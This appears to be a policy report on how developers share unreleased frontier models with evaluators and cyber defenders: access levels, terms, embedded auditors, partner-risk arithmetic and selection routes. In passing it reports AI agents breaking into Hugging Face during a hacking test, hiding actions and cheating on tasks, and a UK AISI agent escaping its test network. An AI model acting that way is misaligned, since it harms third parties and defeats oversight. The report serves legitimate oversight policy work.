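| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, versions with safeguards off, basic facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangers; finding none gives only basic reassurance |
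| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
| AL3 | AL2 plus the model's internal state, the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports; more than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, including hidden abilities, and whether the developer's own claims hold up |

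The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. A covered frontier model has by definition crossed a threshold for cyber capabilities, so under this scheme its evaluators should normally have at least AL2. The paper argues that developers could already provide AL2 safely. It reported no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on work with open models.

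Deeper access doesn't remove every doubt about a test's results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. For example, even a white-box study of a model in a simulated bank may not show how the model would behave in a real one.

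A government tester may also want to keep secrets from a company, such as test questions based on classified knowledge of weapons. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. The researchers expect this protection to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for government testers.

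### What a defender needs

Defenders don't need most of this access. A bank that wants to repair its payment software doesn't need the training data or log-probabilities. The chain of thought may help an engineer follow why the model suspects a flaw, but a working demonstration on a test copy of the software is better evidence. The bank does need enough usage to search millions of lines of code, and a model that won't refuse to discuss attacks.

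Refusals can block legitimate security work. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs of a cyberattack in the summer of 2026, the model's cybersecurity filters interfered until OpenAI switched them off, a step METR called crucial. A bank engineer who asks a model to prove that a flaw in the bank's own system is exploitable could run into the same filters. Defenders may therefore need some filters relaxed. The developer can limit this to named staff and systems, and does not need to supply a helpful-only version.

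Some defenders don't need access to the model themselves. If the maker of a hospital's software has early access and fixes the flaws, the hospital needs only the patch. The order's provision for small operators, as printed in the Federal Register, covers cybersecurity services as well as tools. A security firm could run the model for fifty rural hospitals, so that only one organisation would need a login instead of fifty.

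### How much time to allow

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Few evaluators have had that long. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had eight days to test two early versions of GPT-5.5. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

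Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less mostly have to use tests they already have, and can't rerun the ones that went wrong. Extra documents are of little use to a team without time to read them, but log-probabilities can save time by reducing the number of samples the team needs. The American window of up to 30 days contains about 20 to 22 working days, so it could meet the European figure only if a developer offers the full window.

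The right length of early access for defenders depends on how long they take to fix flaws. Finding a flaw in the first week is little help if the fix takes two months to test and install. But a longer access period also gives a thief more time to steal a login. An agency could ask applicants how long their last few urgent patches took and set the period from the answers.

### Terms of access: METR at OpenAI

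The confidentiality rules in Section 3 of the order cover only the government's access, and the order doesn't mention publication. Terms for trusted partners therefore have to come from the unpublished framework or from each partner's contract with the developer.

One case shows how much the purpose of access, its depth and the number of recipients affect the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood researcher investigate at its offices, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

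The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, what repairs it planned, or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this. METR could therefore give a detailed account of the attack but could not judge how unusual it was.

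OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days of access, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents at work and finished with about 1,300. Their understanding changed a good deal as the data grew. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name. The published report would probably have contained that mistake if OpenAI had held them to two days.

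They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The transcripts showed only what the agents did under the conditions of the original test. Running the model would have let them change one condition at a time, for instance by giving the agents solvable tasks to see whether the agents still cheated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run such models and analyse their training data.

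OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of its scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. It wrote that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

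Such a statement tells readers whether to worry about the gaps, as long as the evaluator feels free to complain. METR admitted that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. A better contract would have done little about this, because the developer could still decline to invite METR next time.

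### Publication, ownership and legal protection

Almost everything an evaluator learns through early access is confidential, so the developer can remove nearly any finding if the contract lets it remove "non-public information". A narrower clause would list what the evaluator must withhold, such as customer data, details of the model's design, and instructions that would help an attacker. It would also forbid redactions made only because a finding is embarrassing, and let the evaluator say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

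Developers have been slow to accept this in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so the dispute is largely about what counts as confidential.

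A defender's findings need different treatment. Suppose a bank uses an early model to find a flaw in a database program that thousands of other companies also run. Publishing the flaw at once would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave the other companies exposed. The access agreement should require the bank to tell the database's maker, and should specify whether the bank also reports to Gold Eagle and when it may publish. The model's developer has no good claim to own the finding, although it may reasonably ask for statistics on how the model performed.

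Permitted use also matters more for defenders, because many are businesses with products to sell. An agreement can limit them to repairing systems they run or supply, and bar them from building products on the model before release or using its answers to train a rival model. Without such limits, companies may apply for access to get a commercial head start and describe their purpose as security work.

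Testers also need protection from lawsuits and suspended accounts, because attempts to jailbreak a model normally break its terms of service. CAISI has a waiver for this, but a private evaluator has to negotiate its own. Under Section 4 of the order, the Attorney General must prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for good-faith testers. A tester who attacks its own network has authorisation, so it shouldn't need an exception. But an agent can escape the test network, as UK AISI's did in July 2026, and a developer's waiver doesn't bind the owner of a computer that the agent then enters. The agreement should at least specify who pays for the damage and require the tester to stop and report the escape.

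The developer's own staff may need protection too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the public account given by one of the two. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be careful about what they tell outsiders. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, which asks for protection from retaliation.

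### Embedded evaluators

The September pledges went well beyond a few days of visits. Amodei promised to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. They would also check that the company keeps its safety commitments, which makes them auditors as well as evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits and argue that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to non-public information.

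Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

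Only one evaluator, METR, has these terms so far. It is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Giving a new evaluator less access at first is sensible, but there is no obvious reason to give it less freedom to publish, since it has less confidential information to reveal.

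OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. The fullest public terms are those of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months with selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report any refusal to confirm.

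The rule on confirmation protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that documents often leave out, such as whether managers overruled a safety concern in a meeting. Thezvi objects that the evaluators cannot see the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three former OpenAI safety researchers whom the company dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance, but the published terms support their main point. Evaluators get selected materials for a fixed period, which is less access than an employee has, though far more than an evaluator gets from a week of queries.

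Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the remedies under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from embedding at two companies at once. Observers would protect trade secrets but make staff less candid, and METR has asked to interview staff in private. A rule against working at two companies would do less damage if it applied to individual evaluators rather than whole organisations, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few organisations could replace it.

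### How many partners to admit

Two hundred companies with logins are harder to supervise than a team of six in the developer's offices, and each company adds some risk that an attacker gets the model or access to it. The calculation below shows how that risk grows, using invented probabilities and sums of money because nobody has published reliable estimates.

If each partner has a chance p of causing a leak during the access period, and partners leak independently, the chance that none of n partners leaks is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

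Admitting one more partner lowers the chance of no leak from (1 − p)^n to (1 − p)^(n+1). The difference, p(1 − p)^n, is the chance that the new partner leaks and none of the others does. If a leak costs L, the new partner is worth admitting only if its expected benefit exceeds p(1 − p)^n × L. The table uses p = 0.2% and L = $1 billion.

| Partners already admitted | Chance of at least one leak | Benefit the next partner must bring |
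|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $2.00 million |
| 20 | 3.9% | $1.92 million |
| 50 | 9.5% | $1.81 million |
| 100 | 18.1% | $1.64 million |
| 200 | 33.0% | $1.34 million |

The reported sizes of the GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 groups match the table's rows for 20 and 100 partners, so those partner numbers are realistic, though the risk figures may not be.

The benefit in this rule is only what early access adds. For a bank that would receive the model at its public release anyway, the agency should count only the few weeks of earlier repairs. The gain from each additional organisation usually shrinks as the group grows. The first bank to examine a shared payment program may find most of its flaws, leaving almost none for the tenth to find.

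The benefit required of each new partner falls as the group grows, because the formula counts only the harm from the first leak and a larger group is more likely to have leaked already. This can give perverse results. If every partner brings $1.5 million, the rule rejects the first applicant, whose expected cost is $2 million, even though admitting 400 partners would bring $600 million against an expected loss of about $551 million. An agency should therefore compare the totals for whole groups as well as judging applicants one at a time. If each leak does fresh harm, for example because different attackers get the model, each partner's expected cost stays at p × L, or $2 million, and admitting all 400 is no longer worthwhile.

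Partners' risks are rarely independent, because partners may share a cloud provider, login service or contractor. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% risk of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared login service fails and exposes everyone. Each partner's total risk is about 0.2%. If those risks were fully independent, the chance of at least one leak with 50 partners would be 9.5%. With the shared service, it falls to 5.0%, and with 200 partners it falls to 18%. But a failure of the shared service would be much worse than a leak from one partner, because it would expose every partner. If an agency makes all 50 partners use a new platform that adds a 5% risk of its own to independent risks of 0.2% each, the chance of at least one leak rises from 9.5% to 14%.

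Partners also differ in risk. If 45 partners each carry a 0.1% risk of a leak and five each carry 1.1%, the average is still 0.2% and the chance of a leak is still about 9.5%. Removing the five riskiest partners lowers that chance to 4.4%. An agency worried about the size of its list would do better to find and remove those five than to cut ten names at random.

When partners differ in risk and benefit, the rule multiplies each applicant's own leak risk by the chance that no existing partner leaks. Suppose 50 ordinary partners already have access and two more organisations apply. A hospital network would bring $6 million in benefits but has a 1% risk of a leak, so its expected cost is about $9 million and the agency should turn it down. A testing firm would bring only $1 million in benefits, but its risk is 0.05% and its expected cost is about $450,000, so the agency should admit it.

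The agency could still help the hospital network by giving it shallower access. If the network used a supervised service with the safeguards on, a leak might cost $200 million rather than $1 billion. The expected cost of its access would fall to about $1.8 million, so the network would qualify even if the safeguards halved the benefit to $3 million.

All of these answers depend heavily on p, which is the hardest number to estimate. If p is 2% rather than 0.2%, the chance of at least one leak among 50 partners is 64%. Specialist evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, although it believes neither exposed sensitive information. The calculation is more reliable for comparing two applicants, or two depths of access for the same applicant, than for setting the total number of partners.

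## Finding candidates

An agency can compare only the organisations it has heard of. Under Executive Order 14409, developers and the government choose trusted partners together, so most names will probably come from developers unless officials look elsewhere. The agency also needs a pool of candidates before a model arrives, because a formal search usually takes months, far longer than the 30-day review window.

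| Route | Who may enter | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's programme | Organisations that the developer invites or that fill in its form | The developer, sometimes with officials | Eight weeks between Project Glasswing's first and second intakes; OpenAI promises applicants no date |
| Sector body | The body's members | The body and the developer | No published figure |
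| Open call | Anyone who meets the terms of the notice | The agency | About three months for a NIST consortium in 2023–24 |
| Contract or grant | Bidders and applicants | The agency, under its purchasing or grant rules | About four months planned for UK AISI's first safety grants |
| Appointment of experts (EU) | Specialists independent of developers | The European Commission | Months to fill a panel; less to appoint someone already on it |
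| Standing research center | Centers that an agency already sponsors | The sponsor | One task order under an existing contract |
| Public register | Auditors that file the required information | A state agency | Until 2028 or 2029 in California |

### Developers' own programmes

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

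Nine of the eleven are technology or security companies. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The new members' home countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

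Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic also judged members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours companies whose software thousands of others run, which makes sense if the goal is to find flaws in shared code. An attack on any single hospital or water company would affect far fewer people.

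In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply to the Defense tier. The Red Team tier, open only to organisations, allows authorised attacks to test a system. The Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members will join, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this tier.

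The Specialized tier is the clearest public example of a developer and the government choosing users together. CNA doesn't report which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant. At the end of November, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified government security teams could also use the newer Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's cloud service for government work.

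An agency should ask a developer to nominate organisations that repair software quickly, since Glasswing's results suggest that the model can already find more flaws than they can fix. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that 33 organisations found about 129,000 flaws between April and July and that Anthropic found about 5,500 more, while software makers had released just over 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, and some repairs were still in progress, but the gap is very large. Anthropic considers checking, disclosing and patching flaws the bottleneck.

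OpenAI's Daybreak is larger and takes applications from the public. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It considers applicants' identity, the risk, the intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying OpenAI's products doesn't guarantee approval.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Red, which is open only to approved organisations, adds specialised cyber models and reduces refusals on the strongest general ones. Much of the access Daybreak grants is therefore to less restricted versions of models already on sale, which isn't early access. An agency could still use the list to find organisations that have passed OpenAI's checks.

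Developers are less likely to think of organisations they don't already deal with, as OpenAI's account-representative rule for GPT-5.6 suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that small and open-source developers similarly fear that a framework the government discusses with a handful of large companies will favour them.

An agency can check for this kind of bias fairly easily by asking how many of a developer's nominees were already paying customers and which sectors have no nominee.

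Developers choose evaluators in the same way. Anthropic selected the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September. Anthropic's *Partnerships* says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An agency that accepts a developer's nominee also has to consider who pays the evaluator.

### Sector bodies

Banks, hospitals and utilities already share warnings of attacks through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership bodies that each serve one sector. An ISAC knows many small operators that a developer has never heard of. It may also know which of them answer the phone at night and which have nobody who can install a patch.

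In September OpenAI announced a pilot with the Multi-State ISAC, which serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, along with training and direct help in checking flaws and coordinating repairs. OpenAI has also held meetings with utilities. Participants in the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and together they serve more than half of the US population.

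Even a good sector body has no reason to nominate an organisation outside its membership. A public hospital can be nominated through the Multi-State ISAC, but a private one would need the health sector's own body. Some bodies charge fees, and their committee members tend to be large organisations that can spare the staff. An agency can check whether the nominees are similar in size to the membership as a whole. If half the members are small utilities but all ten nominees are large ones, it should ask for more names.

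### Open calls and consortia

In an open call, the agency publishes a notice and organisations apply. NIST invited applications to its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and announced more than 200 members the following February. The consortium worked on guidelines and measurement methods, and membership did not give access to unreleased models. Still, NIST learned of many more organisations than it could have found through five developers.

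Universities and large companies are more likely to answer than a two-person IT department, because they employ staff to read government notices and fill in forms. The result may be a long list of members, few of which do any work. A short form makes it easier for small organisations to apply. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks what an organisation protects and how the credits would help it find and fix flaws, and tells applicants not to submit sensitive security details. An agency could collect those details later, from the few applicants that look promising.

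A consortium can also begin by invitation. CISA set up its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021, and the first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Verizon. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports that CISA's advisory committee later urged the agency to explain how organisations could join.

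Gold Eagle may have the same problem. The administration developed the clearinghouse with open-source partners and infrastructure companies, but MeriTalk reports that the administration did not name them. Those partners would be natural candidates for early access, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a small organisation.

### Contracts and grants

A contract is useful when the agency can describe the work it wants, such as a set of tests for chemical weapons. Contracts are therefore better for finding evaluators than for finding defenders, because a bank repairing its own software isn't selling the government anything.

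UK AISI has used both contracts and grants. Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, signed up specialist firms such as Trail of Bits and Faculty in 2023 to help build its testing. In October 2024 UK AISI opened a first round of grants for research on the wider effects of AI on society. It offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects and planned to make the awards in February 2025. The winner of such a grant may never use an unreleased model, but the agency can see the team's work before trusting it with one.

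In 2025, the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covered software to test agents. Separate lots allow a biosecurity laboratory to bid for the work it understands without also needing expertise in cybersecurity.

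Small teams with the right skills may never bid, because tender documents are long and payment often arrives late. An agency can see this in its own records if a contract attracts only one bid or the same three firms win every round. It should then find out who else could have done the work and ask them why they did not bid.

### Independent experts under EU law

The American scheme depends on developers agreeing to share a model, but the European Union can demand access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, or to check compliance with the Act when the developer's information is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this for it. It can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its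 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The experts can come from the scientific panel that Article 68 establishes or from elsewhere. Either way, they must have expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Commission chooses the panel's members from people who answer a public call. Its rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Act requires fair representation by gender and geography.

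Each panel member must publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The panel can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation under Article 92.

The independence rule excludes many of the people who know these models best, because they work for a developer or receive money from one. If the rule is too strict, the Commission could end up with distinguished academics who have never tested a frontier model. It could guard against this by giving candidates a practical exercise on an older model. Article 92 is better suited to investigations than to early access, since the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market.

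### Federally funded research centers as assessors

An agency may already sponsor an organisation with suitable staff and buildings. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists memo dated 9 October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes that the Defense Department have federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) test models under Section 3 of the order. The centers would evaluate models without becoming trusted partners. Liu separately wants NIST to publish criteria for those partners.

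Liu's main objection to the present scheme is that the NSA helps write the classified benchmark and its Director then decides which models meet it. No outsider checks for mistakes. The Director could wrongly designate a model, which would delay its release and cost the developer money, or could miss a dangerous one. Developers can't see the benchmark or confirm that officials apply it equally to every company, so they have less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

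Because their sponsors fund them, a developer has little financial hold over FFRDCs. They also have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. The memo names four centers:

- the National Security Engineering Center, which MITRE runs
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

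The Software Engineering Institute set the precedent when it helped the Defense Department create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a system for checking the security of defence contractors.

Under the plan, the agencies named in the order would still write the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would issue a task order to one of the centers, and the developer would give that center access. The center would test the model in an isolated environment, possibly with repeated jailbreak attempts, and keep full logs. In a classified report, it would rate the model on each standard as above the threshold, not above it, or undetermined. The NSA Director would then decide. The government already divides the work this way for cloud services under its FedRAMP programme, where independent assessors examine a service and an agency official decides whether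 to accept the risk.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million in each later year, with a smaller one-year pilot if money is short. The Defense Department budgets this kind of work in staff-years, which Congress caps at 6,053. The plan would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the cap. Of these, 20 to 30 would go to the evaluations and the rest to secure infrastructure and reports. The federation calls the staffing estimate "very general and hypothetical".

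It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, with roughly one staff-year of testing per model. If models arrived evenly and each took 30 days, one to three evaluations would usually be under way, with about 12 to 16 testers on each. But developers don't coordinate their releases. If four of them submitted models in the same month, each model would get only five to eight testers, and the center would have to rush the work or keep a developer waiting.

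The first-year cost is also three to seven and a half times CAISI's annual budget, so the money could go to CAISI instead. Liu replies that CAISI is too small to test this many models within 30 days, and that officials are unlikely to give it the role because it lacks national security status. The first reply isn't convincing, because the centers would need new money too. In the second, Liu overlooks CAISI's agreements with developers, which already allow testing in classified settings. The better argument for the centers is that they already have the buildings and cleared staff.

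The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has concerns about FFRDCs in general, including poor oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and centers that take on work outside their original mission. Liu answers that these are problems of management and cost and do little to reduce the centers' technical ability.

The memo is less persuasive about the centers' independence from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four. The NSA itself sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and that center would be in an awkward position if it thought the NSA's benchmark was bad. Liu concedes that the centers "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. This is probably true for honest technical mistakes, because a second team would catch some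 of them. It is less clear that a center would resist its sponsor in a serious dispute. If a center's findings matched what the NSA wanted for years, Congress would have reason to look more closely.

### California's registers of auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that should eventually produce public lists of AI auditors. The first, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone must register before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

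To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure. The auditor doesn't have to pass a test. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and they must disclose in each report any important gaps in their access. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules.

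The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, so the final cost may differ.

SB 813 is more selective. Under the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have expert staff and can assess risks, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending designated organisations on grounds that include false statements and cybersecurity lapses. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s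 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations.

A federal agency could use the registry to find out who sells audits, and the SB 813 list to find out who has met some standard of competence. Neither law gives auditors the right to see an unreleased model. Organisations that test what models can do may be missing from both lists, since their work isn't an audit of compliance with California law. SB 813 defines an independent verification organisation as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it also lets organisations register without auditing compliance with state law. The state agency will have to resolve this ambiguity in its criteria.

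If the registry fills up with consulting firms that have never tested a frontier model, it will be of little use for finding evaluators. An agency could check this by asking a sample of the firms for a past report.

### A rural hospital and a small open-source project

Suppose a county-owned hospital has 25 beds and two IT staff. It would fall far short of Anthropic's figure of 100 million people. The company that makes its patient-record software might reach that figure and pass on the patches, but it can't repair a badly configured login server at the hospital or replace an old scanner that no longer gets updates.

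The hospital could apply to Anthropic's Defense tier as an infrastructure operator, or to OpenAI for subsidised access. OpenAI's list of priority groups doesn't name hospitals, but includes local governments, nonprofits and other organisations with limited security resources. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to the programme. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, so it wouldn't pay for a third person to use the model while the other two keep the hospital running.

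The hospital would probably do better with a security firm that runs the model on its behalf, which OpenAI allows through its partner programme. The Multi-State ISAC could also help, since the hospital is publicly owned. The other routes are of little use to the hospital because it probably has no time to answer an open call, isn't selling research or audits, and can't become an FFRDC.

Anthropic's criterion might fit a small open-source library that one volunteer maintains and thousands of products use, but the company would first have to notice that the library exists. The best-known projects have an advantage. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that more than 30 projects, including cURL, Go and Python, had joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative. OpenAI later counted 41 open-source projects under review, with 858 possible flaws and 263 patches, of which maintainers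 had accepted 143. Even ready-made patches need review, and a volunteer may have little time for it.

The volunteer could apply alone, but OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key and to pass an identity check, which could exclude maintainers who work under a pseudonym. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the volunteer would have to use a weaker model for more sensitive work. A grant for time spent reviewing patches might be more useful than access. The Linux Foundation, as a Glasswing partner, could also examine the library for the volunteer.

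An agency could find such projects by asking twenty hospitals, banks and utilities for lists of the components in their software, and looking for small projects that appear on many of the lists. After the next model's release, it could ask the same organisations whether a patch, a warning or any other help had reached them before the public got the model.

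## Writing the criteria

Two officials may disagree about whether a bank is a "trusted partner" if one has dealt with it for ten years and the other has never met its staff. Executive Order 14409 gives them no way to settle the disagreement. A usable criterion is based on a fact that both can look up, such as how many days the bank took to install its last ten urgent patches.

Assessors can agree on how a criterion applies and still choose the wrong organisations. NIST admits organisations to its AI consortium first come, first served, if they send a complete letter of interest, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026). Two clerks would apply that rule identically, but it would be a poor way to allocate 20 places for access to an unreleased model, because the fastest applicant may have nothing to repair.

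An agency can test a draft criterion by giving two assessors the same 40 old or invented applications. Suppose both pass 22, both fail 8, and they split on 10, with each assessor passing five that the other fails. They agree on 75% of the applications, but each passes 27 of the 40, and two people passing applications at random at that rate would agree about 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The agency should then use the ten split cases to find the words that the assessors read differently, and rewrite them.

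### Wording for seven criteria

The figures in this table are examples. An agency should set its own after looking at what real applicants can do.

| Criterion | Bad wording | Good wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | "Would benefit from access" | "Names a task for the access period, and has tried it with a strong model already on sale" | A short plan; the record of the trial and where the older model fell short |
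| Technical competence | "Is a recognised leader in its field" | Evaluator: "Has completed two evaluations of AI agents in the relevant field in the past 24 months; open-weight models count." Defender: "Has staff who have confirmed and fixed flaws that an AI model reported" | Evaluator: reports and test logs. Defender: records that follow a flaw from report to repair |
| Information security | "Follows industry best practice" | "Only named staff can reach the model, each uses a physical security key, and the applicant can cut off all access within an hour" | A recent outside security test of the systems involved; the result of a timed drill |
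| Independence | "Is free from undue influence" | "No developer controls the applicant, appoints its directors or pays it according to its findings. The applicant lists every other payment, shareholding, job and job offer from a developer in the past 24 months" | Share register, list of funders, contracts, signed staff declarations |
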